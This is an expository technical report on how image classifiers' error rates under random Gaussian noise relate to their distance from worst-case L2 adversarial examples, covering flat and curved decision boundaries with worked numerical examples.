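# How a classifier's errors under random noise relate to its weakness to worst-case L2 perturbations

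## Random noise, worst-case perturbations and the set of errors around an image

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary test pictures may still change its label when the pixels change slightly. Researchers test for this in two ways. One is to add random noise, most often Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve. The other is to act as an attacker who knows the classifier and search for the smallest change that makes it fail. A successful search produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier labels incorrectly.

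The relationship between errors under random noise and weakness to worst-case perturbations is mostly a question of geometry in spaces with thousands of dimensions. It also matters in practice, because counting errors on noisy images is easy, whereas finding the exact distance to the closest adversarial example is computationally intractable for large networks.

### The gap between random and chosen changes

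The contrast between random noise and worst-case perturbations dates back to the first study of adversarial examples in deep networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Some of its experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each and brightness values from 0 to 1. Two small networks made no errors on training digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel, and at 0.3 they misclassified 5% and 4.3% of the digits. Yet chosen changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced both networks to zero accuracy on the same digits. In another demonstration, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but 51% were still classified correctly.

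Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead attributed them to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes are distinct properties. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, quantified the difference. Where the classifier's boundary is nearly flat, a change in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the smallest harmful one to cause an error, where n is the number of input coordinates. If that is right, a smooth boundary in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce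 a large gap between the two kinds of robustness, even without pockets.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust to worst-case perturbations as human vision. The standard network they use as an example correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

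### The error set and two ways to measure it

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both failures as properties of a single object. An image x₀ is a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each input coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so n = 3,072. The error set E consists of all inputs near x₀ that the classifier gets wrong, counting x₀'s own label as correct. Two numbers then describe E as seen from x₀:

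$$\mu = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[x_0 + z \in E\right], \qquad r = \min_{x \in E} \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_2 .$$

The noise error rate μ is the probability that a noisy copy of the image x₀ lands in E. The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The distance r to the nearest error is the L2 (straight-line) length of the smallest change that moves x₀ into E. If the classifier mislabels the clean image, r is zero.

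Both μ and r are defined for a single image. Averaging μ over a test set gives the error rate on noisy test images, and Ford and colleagues define adversarial robustness as the share of images whose r exceeds a chosen radius. Some authors, including Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, count any change of the predicted label instead of any wrong label. The two conventions give the same set when the classifier labels the unperturbed image correctly.

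The definition of E assumes that noise never changes the correct label. This is hardly controversial for changes too small to see, but for heavy noise it is a convention. It is harder to defend for MNIST digits with noise of standard deviation 1, since if people can barely read a digit, it is a little harsh to count the classifier's failure as an error. Ford and colleagues state the assumption openly and note that work on random corruptions commonly makes it too. The assumption simplifies the geometry. With the correct label fixed, E is the region where the classifier outputs any other label, so the edge of E is the classifier's own decision boundary, and the boundary between the true classes can be ignored.

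### How long a noise vector is

Random noise and a worst-case perturbation can be compared by their L2 lengths. Let the noise be z = (z₁, …, zₙ), with independent Gaussian coordinates of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its squared length is the sum of the zᵢ², and each term averages σ², so the sum averages nσ². Single terms vary a lot, but over thousands of independent terms the variations mostly cancel. The squared length has a standard deviation of σ²√(2n), which is a fraction √(2/n) of its mean. For n = 3,072 that fraction is 2.6%, and the corresponding fraction for the length itself is about half of that.

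Almost every noise vector therefore has a length close to σ√n. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, this length is 0.1 × 55.4, or about 5.54, and nearly all samples fall between 5.3 and 5.8. The noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it, with practically none in the interior. In three dimensions, by contrast, the same σ gives a typical length of 0.17, but individual vectors commonly measure anything from 0.03 to 0.34. *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025), a note that draws on Roman Vershynin's textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*, points out that the spread of the length does not shrink to zero as n grows, so the shell is thin only relative to its radius.

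The contrast in the old MNIST result is starker in these units. Noise at 0.3 per pixel has a length of about 8.4 (0.3 × √784) and caused errors on one digit in twenty, while chosen changes with an average length of 1.6 to 1.8 caused errors on all of them. The attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Salvatore and colleagues caps the change to each pixel value rather than the L2 length, but this cap also limits the L2 length to at most 8/255 × 55.4, or about 1.74.

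The relation between μ and r depends on the shape of E as well as the length of the noise. If E were everything farther than 5.54 from x₀, about half of all noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would be errors, yet the nearest error would be as far away as a typical noisy copy. If E were instead a very thin sliver whose tip comes within 0.01 of x₀, a tiny perturbation could cause an error, but random noise would almost never do so. The definitions allow both cases, so any useful link between noise errors and worst-case errors has to come from the shape of E in real classifiers. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a decision boundary that appears far away in most randomly chosen two-dimensional slices through an image, although it is always very close in some directions.

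### Turning probabilities into standard deviations

A noise vector of length 5.54 spreads that length over 3,072 coordinates. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 0.1. This is why the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, Φ, appears throughout the subject. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01.

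The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.001) ≈ −3.09 and Φ⁻¹(0.000001) ≈ −4.75. It is negative for every probability below one half. Cutting an error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of ten thousand, only about doubles the number of standard deviations. This matters for security because r is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ) when the boundary is flat, so for a fixed σ the same cut in the error rate μ only about doubles r.

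### Finding nearby errors

Researchers can estimate μ by sampling, for example by adding noise to an image a thousand times and counting the classifier's mistakes. Ford and colleagues often fixed μ at 1% instead and looked for the noise scale at which each image reached that error rate. The distance r is much harder to compute. They note that finding it exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every test image, so in practice researchers search for errors and report the closest one they find.

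The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. PGD computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves the image a small step in a direction that raises the loss, and, if the step has left the permitted region around x₀, moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It repeats this many times, often from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues used a cap on each pixel value and stepped along the sign of the gradient:

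$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x_0+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where S is the set of permitted changes, Π the projection back into the region, α the step size, L the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. The version for L2 distance steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and projects onto a ball.

PGD gives only an upper bound on r. If it finds an error at distance 0.3, r is at most 0.3, but a closer error may exist where the gradient does not lead. For the same reason, a failed search does not rule out nearby errors. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. The bound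 also depends on the choice of attack. For one panda photograph, Ford and colleagues found an error at distance 0.189 when they steered the search towards a particular wrong class, and another at 0.024 when they let it end in any wrong class. Published robustness scores have a similar limitation, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because the share of images that withstand one attack is only an upper bound on the share that withstand every attack.

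### Training against each kind of error

Two training methods correspond to the two measurements. Adversarial training shows the network the worst perturbations that an attack can find within a set radius ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form with a fast, simple attack, and Mądry and colleagues wrote down the general objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

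At each training step, PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. The network then updates its parameters on the perturbed images as usual. In effect, adversarial training tries to push the nearest error out beyond ε. Its protection depends on how good the inner search was. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives this as the reason many consider the method less reliable, because it defends against the attacks that the trainer anticipated and a novel one may still succeed.

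Gaussian augmentation replaces the inner maximum with an average over random noise, so it targets μ directly. It needs no search and therefore takes far less computation. In Ford and colleagues' version, the training program draws a noise scale uniformly between zero and an upper limit, such as 0.4, then adds fresh Gaussian noise of that scale to the image. It keeps the original label, so training, like the test, assumes that the noise doesn't change the correct label.

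### One phenomenon or two

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". In their networks, nearby errors lay roughly as far away as one would expect from the noise error rate if the boundary were flat, so they don't find the closeness of these errors surprising. They expect progress on one problem to bring progress on the other. The version presented at the ICML conference, by Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) under the same title, therefore proposes test error on noisy images as a measure of adversarial defences that is practical to compute.

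Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) give nearly the opposite advice in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even random changes up to ten times the size of a successful attack rarely altered a network's label, and they call additive noise "inefficient for eradicating or detecting adversarial examples", in training or testing. Ford and colleagues report that Gaussian augmentation moderately improves robustness to attacks, but when Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with random noise, they saw no significant drop in susceptibility and a large drop in accuracy.

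## The flat-boundary case: computing the nearest error from the noise error rate

The simplest error set has a single flat edge. A two-class linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b, and picks a label by its sign. Its decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). If the classifier labels the clean point x₀ correctly, the error set E is the half-space on the other side of that boundary. When E is a half-space, the noise error rate μ exactly determines the distance r from x₀ to the nearest error.

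### From error rate to distance

Suppose f(x₀) is positive. The shortest route to the boundary runs along its normal, the direction perpendicular to it, which is the direction of w. A step of length t against w lowers f by t‖w‖, so the boundary lies at distance

$$r = \frac{f(x_0)}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves this as a lemma and gives the perturbation that achieves it, a multiple of w.

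Let u be the unit vector that points from x₀ straight at the boundary, and split a noise vector z into a part along u and a part parallel to the boundary. The parallel part doesn't change f, so x₀ + z is an error exactly when u·z ≥ r.

The quantity u·z is the sum of the terms uᵢzᵢ. Each zᵢ is an independent Gaussian with variance σ², so the sum is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²). The bracket equals 1 because u has length 1. So out of n noisy coordinates only one number matters, and it has standard deviation σ whatever the direction of the boundary and whatever n is. It follows that

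$$\mu = \Pr[u \cdot z \ge r] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues use this formula as their reference for neural networks. At μ = 1/2, the boundary passes through x₀. If μ is higher, the classifier mislabels the clean point, so r is zero by definition.

### The numbers for a CIFAR-10 image

Ford and colleagues work through a case with σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, the nearest error is at distance r ≈ 0.23. This distance is the same in any dimension, while the typical noise length given earlier grows from 0.17 for n = 3 to 5.54 for n = 3,072.

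In three dimensions, the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy point. A noise vector has to be longer than 0.23 to cause an error, and only about one in seven is. In 3,072 dimensions, practically every noise vector is more than 20 times that length, but 99% of them still don't cross the boundary because they point in the wrong direction. A vector of length 5.54 crosses only if its angle with u is less than 87.6°, and in so many dimensions nearly all random directions lie within two or three degrees of a right angle to u. Ford and colleagues picture this as a plane slicing a sphere. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface has to pass very near the centre.

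Moving the nearest error farther away requires a much lower error rate in noise. Doubling r from 0.233 to 0.465 at the same noise scale requires a μ of Φ(−4.65), or about 2 in a million. Ford and colleagues give a more extreme case for ImageNet, where even with very heavy noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5.0 away. The formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too low to confirm by sampling. A distance of 5.0 is still small for a photograph of that size. When they used a standard measure of visual similarity to search for the most visibly altered image at each distance, they found almost no perceptible change below 5. They conclude that substantial L2 robustness on ImageNet will probably require a classifier that is almost perfect in heavy noise, or one whose boundary is far from flat.

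With a flat boundary, the error rate at one noise scale also determines the rate at every other scale. If μ is 1% at σ = 0.1, it is about 2 in a million at σ = 0.05, 12% at σ = 0.2 and 28% at σ = 0.4. As the noise grows, the error rate approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. If heavy noise reduces a ten-class classifier to guessing, the classifier is wrong 90% of the time, so a single flat boundary cannot describe it at every scale.

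Reliability engineers use the same formula in the opposite direction, to estimate a probability from a distance. They represent uncertain loads and material strengths as a Gaussian vector, find the nearest point at which the structure fails, and estimate the probability of failure as Φ(−β), where β is the distance to that point in standard deviations. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) credits this distance, the reliability index, to Hasofer and Lind (1974). In one of its examples, an index of 2.74 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.3%. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) notes that the estimate is an upper bound if the failure region is convex, because a convex region lies entirely behind the flat surface that touches it at its nearest point. If a classifier's error set is convex, the nearest error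 is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away. The estimate is less accurate when several failure points are about equally near, which can easily happen for a classifier with many classes.

### Several flat boundaries

A linear classifier with L classes computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Each wrong class has a flat boundary with the correct class where their scores are equal. The error set is therefore a union of K = L − 1 half-spaces at distances r₁, …, r_K, and r is the smallest of these because an attacker will choose the nearest boundary.

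The noise error rate no longer determines r exactly, but it still confines r to a narrow range. The bounds below are an original calculation, not a quoted result. Noise that crosses the nearest boundary always causes an error, so μ is at least Φ(−r/σ). In the other direction, the probability of crossing at least one boundary is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), and none of these is larger than Φ(−r/σ). Hence

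$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \le \mu \le K\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) \;\le\; r \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{K}\right).$$

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so K = 9. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, r lies between 0.23 and 0.31. For the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet task, K = 999 and the upper end rises only to 0.43. The range is narrow because dividing a small probability by 9, or even by 999, changes Φ⁻¹ rather little. For the same reason, pushing errors outwards requires a large reduction in μ.

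Where r lies in the range depends on how the errors are divided among the boundaries. If the other eight boundaries are twice as far away as the nearest, they add at most about 0.001 percentage points to an error rate of 1%, and r is very close to the lower end. If all nine are equally distant and at right angles to one another, r is very close to the upper end. For a given μ, extra boundaries never bring the nearest error closer, so the single-boundary formula gives a pessimistic estimate of r for any linear classifier. In the nine-boundary example, r is at most a third larger than the formula gives.

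Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, use the same union bound to extend their two-class theorems to many classes. This worsens one of their constants, because they have to divide the permitted error rate by L − 1. In their experiments, however, the two-class constant still gave a valid bound, which suggests that the union bound's worst case is not typical.

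### The square root of the dimension

Dividing the typical noise length by r gives the size of the gap between random and worst-case changes for one flat boundary:

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{r} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}.$$

At μ = 1% the gap is 0.43√n, or about 24 for CIFAR-10. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, n is 150,528 and the gap is about 167. The usual claim that random noise must be "√n times" as long as the smallest harmful change is exact when σ = r, where the noise error rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. At any other fixed error rate, the gap is still proportional to √n, but with a different constant.

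Fawzi and colleagues proved the linear version of this result in 2015. They drew noise uniformly from the surface of a sphere around the image and asked how large the sphere could become before more than a fraction ε of its points changed the label. For a linear classifier and any ε below 1/12, they showed that this radius lies between

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}}\; r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1-12\varepsilon}}\; r .$$

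At ε = 1%, the bounds are about 0.31√n and 1.07√n times r, and the Gaussian formula's value of 0.43√n lies between them. The proof uses the area of the cap that the boundary cuts off the sphere. If the cap's flat face lies a fraction τ of the radius from the centre, the cap holds at most 2exp(−τ²n/2) of the sphere's surface. The cap can therefore hold a fixed share of the surface as n grows only if τ shrinks like 1/√n.

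They illustrated the theorem with an artificial task. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels, without using the line's direction. If the brightness shift is 0.1/√n per pixel, where n is the number of pixels, the distance to the boundary stays at 0.1 for every image size, while the tolerated noise grows with n. At n = 2,500, the tolerated noise is at least 15 times the distance to the boundary.

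For linear classifiers, their measurements on real images agree closely with the half-space formula. They trained linear support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, on pairs of classes and scaled every image to length 1. For the digits 4 and 5 from MNIST, the average distance to the boundary was 0.08, and the average noise length at a 1% error rate was 0.97. The ratio is about 12, which matches the formula's prediction of √784/2.33. For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of roughly 23 or 24 against a predicted 24. This second comparison is less precise than it looks because 0.04 is rounded.

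If the noise length ℓ is fixed, the error rate for a flat boundary falls extremely fast as the dimension n grows. A random vector of length ℓ has a component of only about ℓ/√n along any direction chosen in advance, so the error rate for a flat boundary at distance r is about Φ(−r√n/ℓ). Random noise ten times as long as the smallest harmful change would cause an error about once in 70 million tries on a CIFAR-10 image, and essentially never on a 224 × 224 photograph. The insensitivity to random changes that Sutton and colleagues reported for ImageNet networks is therefore what a flat boundary would produce, and does not by itself count against the half-space model.

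The same effect appears outside classification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers linear regression with Gaussian inputs. In this setting, requiring good predictions under all but a small fraction of random perturbations adds error that vanishes as the dimension grows, while the error added by worst-case perturbations does not vanish.

### Semi-random noise

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the semi-random regime, a family of cases between purely random noise and worst-case perturbations. The attacker is given a random m-dimensional subspace S of the n-dimensional space of all perturbations, and searches S for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. When m = n, the attacker can use every direction, so the size of this perturbation is the worst-case distance r. When m = 1, the attacker has only a random line through the image and can choose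 which way to move along it and how far.

For a flat boundary, the attacker's best direction within S is the projection of u onto S, since u itself almost certainly does not lie in S. If the projection has length c, each unit of movement along it brings the image only c closer to the boundary, so the attacker has to travel r/c. The squared length of u is 1, and a random subspace captures, on average, a share of it proportional to the subspace's dimension, so c² averages m/n. The length r_S of the smallest fooling perturbation in S is therefore about √(n/m) times r.

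Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues makes this precise. For a linear classifier with L classes and any small δ,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\; r \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\; r$$

with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ over the choice of subspace, where

$$\zeta_1 = \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \left(\max\left\{\tfrac{1}{e}\,\delta^{2/m},\; 1-\sqrt{2\left(1-\delta^{2/m}\right)}\right\}\right)^{-1}.$$

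Neither constant depends on n, and both approach 1 as m grows. With ten classes, δ = 0.001 and m = 250, the theorem guarantees with probability about 98% that r_S is between 0.85 and 1.22 times √(n/m)·r. For m = 1 and the same δ, the factors are 0.22 and about 1,650. Most of that width is unavoidable because a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

The table applies the rule to the worked example, a flat boundary at distance 0.233 from a CIFAR-10 image. The lengths are typical values, and the one for m = 1 is only a rough guide.

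| Dimensions open to the attacker (of 3,072) | √(n/m) | Length of the smallest fooling perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 4.1 |
| 31 (1%) | 10 | 2.3 |
| 307 (10%) | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| 3,072 (all) | 1 | 0.23 |

An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times larger than the minimum. For m = 31, this factor varies by about 13% from one random subspace to the next. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a perturbation ten times the minimum may still be imperceptible in a complex image, so a linear classifier that is vulnerable in the worst case remains vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and only slightly adversarial. Randomness loses most of its protective effect once an attacker can choose among a few dozen directions, even if those directions were picked at random.

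They extend the theorem to boundaries with limited curvature. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) later found in experiments that the success of L2 attacks inside a subspace depends on the attack's size multiplied by √(m/n), consistent with the rule.

### Other kinds of random noise

Franceschi and colleagues generalized the linear result in two ways. One concerns how to measure the size of a change. The Lp norm raises the absolute change in each coordinate to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is the sum of all the absolute changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any coordinate. They drew noise uniformly from an Lp ball and compared its radius, at a fixed small error rate, with the smallest harmful change in the same norm. Up to constants, the ratio is

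$$n^{1/p}\,\frac{\lVert w \rVert_{p'}}{\lVert w \rVert_2}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p'}=1.$$

For p = 2 this ratio is √n whatever the weights are, but in other norms it depends on the weights. If a classifier uses a single pixel, the L∞ ratio is about 1, because only changes to that pixel affect the output. If its weights have the same size on every pixel, the ratio is √n. For weights in a random direction it is about 0.8√n, so the gap is not specific to L2 distance. Franceschi and colleagues checked the bounds on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 84% accuracy, and the measured noise tolerance fell within them for every p they tried.

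Their other generalization covers Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, or correlated between pixels. A covariance matrix Σ describes such noise, and its component along u has variance uᵀΣu. The derivation at the start of this section then goes through with one substitution:

$$r = -\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma\, u}\;\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Only the noise along the boundary's normal u affects the error rate. If all the variance lies along u, the ratio between the sizes of random and worst-case changes is a constant that does not grow with n. If none of it does, the noise never causes an error and μ is zero, however close the boundary is. Franceschi and colleagues show that these extremes are unusual when the normal points in a random direction. The ratio is then again of order √n, as long as the noise variance is spread over many directions.

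## How the curvature of the decision boundary changes the relation

A neural network's decision boundary bends, so the noise error rate μ no longer fixes the distance r to the nearest error. Even a gentle bend matters in thousands of dimensions. Noise at σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary but about 5.54 parallel to it. Over that sideways distance, a boundary that looks flat close to the image may come much nearer or move away.

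### Curvature as the largest ball that fits

When Fawzi and colleagues extended their linear theorem to curved boundaries in 2016, they measured bending with balls. Take a point p on the boundary between two classes. On each side, find the largest ball that touches the boundary at p and stays entirely on its own side, and let q(p) be the smaller of the two radii. The curvature of the whole boundary is one over the smallest such radius:

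$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\inf_{p}\, q(p)} .$$

A flat boundary has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit against it. A sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

κ is a worst-case measure, so one sharp fold determines its value for the entire boundary, however far the fold is from the image. κ can also be large where the boundary is flat. Two flat sheets of boundary 0.1 apart leave room for a ball of radius only 0.05 between them, so κ is at least 20. Corners where three classes meet don't count, because κ is defined for one pair of classes at a time. If they did count, even a linear classifier could have infinite curvature.

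### Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries

The theorem covers the semi-random regime, in which an attacker searches a random m-dimensional subspace S. For two classes whose boundary has curvature κ and lies at distance r, it requires

$$\kappa \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2\, r}\,\frac{m}{n}.$$

The length r_S of the smallest fooling perturbation in S then satisfies

$$\left(1-0.625\, r\kappa\,\zeta_2\frac{n}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{r_S}{r} \;\le\; \left(1+2.25\, r\kappa\,\zeta_2\frac{n}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

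with probability greater than 1 − 4δ, where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the same functions of m and δ as in the linear theorem. Setting κ = 0 gives back the linear bounds. At the largest curvature that the condition allows, the two brackets equal 0.875 and 1.45, so curvature loosens the linear bounds only moderately. A corollary extends the result to L classes with these two factors and a probability of 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. It needs the curvature condition only for classes whose boundaries are close enough to matter.

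The proof by Fawzi and colleagues replaces the boundary with a sphere of radius 1/κ that touches it at the nearest error. For the upper bound, the sphere lies inside the error set, so any perturbation that reaches the sphere has reached an error. For the lower bound, the sphere lies on the image's side of the boundary, so a perturbation that stays inside it causes no error. The problem then reduces to comparing the distance to a circle with the distance to its tangent line, in a direction at angle θ to the normal. The two distances differ by a fraction of at most 2.25 rκ tan²θ. In a random subspace tan²θ is about n/m, so the permitted curvature shrinks as the dimension grows.

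For purely random noise, the condition is very strict. With m = 1, n = 3,072 and δ = 0.05, ζ₂ is about 1,087, so the radius of curvature 1/κ must be more than 5 × 1,087 × 3,072, or about 17 million, times r. If r = 0.233, the radius must be at least 3.9 million. The cube containing every possible CIFAR-10 image has a diagonal of 55.4, and a boundary with that radius would deviate from a plane by less than 0.0004 across the whole cube. When the condition is met, the guarantee holds with a probability of 80%.

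Much of the strictness comes from ζ₂, which has to allow for random lines almost parallel to the boundary. The required factor falls to about 1,200 for m = 31 and to 79 for m = 250.

Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary instead. Each section contained an image and its nearest error, and extended in a random direction. The curves were close to straight except at corners between classes. For one classifier, their curvature met the corollary's condition when m was 0.1% of n. But the theorem's condition depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, and a curve in one random section can be far straighter than that. The theorem alone therefore does not explain why trained networks come close to the prediction for a flat boundary under random noise.

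### A second-order estimate for Gaussian noise

A rougher calculation, derived for this report, gives a better idea of how much the boundary can curve before the half-space formula r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) becomes inaccurate. It is an approximation, whereas the theorem is a guarantee.

Split the noise into a part t that points from the clean point x₀ straight at the nearest error and n − 1 sideways coordinates yᵢ. Near its closest point, a smooth boundary is approximately a paraboloid, a description that *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) also uses. With the sideways axes suitably turned, the paraboloid has one bend κᵢ along each of them. These are the principal curvatures. Count κᵢ as positive where the error set bulges towards the image and negative where the boundary wraps round the image. The noisy point is then an error when

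$$t \;\ge\; r + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\kappa_i\, y_i^2 .$$

Each yᵢ² averages σ². If the curvature is spread over many directions, the sum stays close to its average, for the same reason that noise vectors all have nearly the same length. The curved boundary therefore produces about as many errors as a flat one at a shifted distance:

$$\mu \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r_{\text{eff}}}{\sigma}\right), \qquad r_{\text{eff}} = r + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\kappa_i .$$

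If every κᵢ has the same value κ, the shift is about σ²nκ/2.

Suppose again that r = 0.233, σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, with κ = 0.01 in every direction. The radius of curvature is 100, more than 400 times r and nearly twice the diagonal of the image cube, so the boundary would look straight in any two-dimensional picture. Yet the curvature shifts the effective distance by 0.01 × 3,072 × 0.01 / 2, or about 0.154. If the error set bulges towards the image, the effective distance rises to 0.387 and the noise error rate drops to 0.006%. If the boundary wraps round the image, the effective distance falls to 0.079 and the rate rises to 21%. The table gives the rates for other radii of curvature, with the nearest error always at 0.233. The rates for the smaller radii are calculated from the exact geometry of a sphere.

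| Radius of curvature | Noise error rate, error set bulging towards the image | Noise error rate, boundary wrapping round the image |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (flat) | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.65% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0.22% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 21% |
| 50 | 3 in 100 million | 77% |
| 10 | practically zero | practically 100% |

The bulging case is the worrying one for security because the half-space formula overestimates the distance to the nearest error. A tester who measures a 0.006% error rate under noise and applies the formula concludes that the nearest error is 0.39 away, when it is 0.233 away. With a wrapped boundary, the formula underestimates the distance, giving 0.08. In the extreme wrapped case, the boundary is a sphere centred on the image.

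More noise can mean fewer errors when the error set bulges. With a radius of 100, the error rate peaks at about 0.008% near σ = 0.12 and then declines, because heavier noise carries more copies sideways past the bulge. Measuring the error rate μ at two noise scales can reveal this curvature. The value of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is the same at every scale if the boundary is flat, but changes in proportion to σ² if it is curved. Plotting the values against σ² and extending the line back to σ = 0 then recovers r. In the wrapped example, the formula gives 0.195 at σ = 0.05 and 0.079 at σ = 0.1, which extrapolates to 0.233 at σ = 0. This works only as long as the paraboloid still describes the boundary where the noisy copies land.

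The shift depends only on the sum of the principal curvatures, so opposite bends cancel. If half the directions have κᵢ = 0.01 and the other half −0.01, μ stays at about 1%, although the boundary still counts as curved under Fawzi and colleagues' definition. A few sharp bends can also matter less than many slight ones. If ten directions have a radius of curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, the noise error rate is about 0.3% when those ten bulge and about 4% when they wrap. The effect is larger when all 3,071 directions bend the same way, each a hundred times less sharply.

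This requirement is much weaker than the theorem's. For the half-space formula to stay within 10% of the true r in the example, the sum of the principal curvatures must be between about −4.7 and 4.7. If the curvatures all have the same sign, these limits correspond to an average radius of 660, but if they cancel, the limits don't imply any particular radius.

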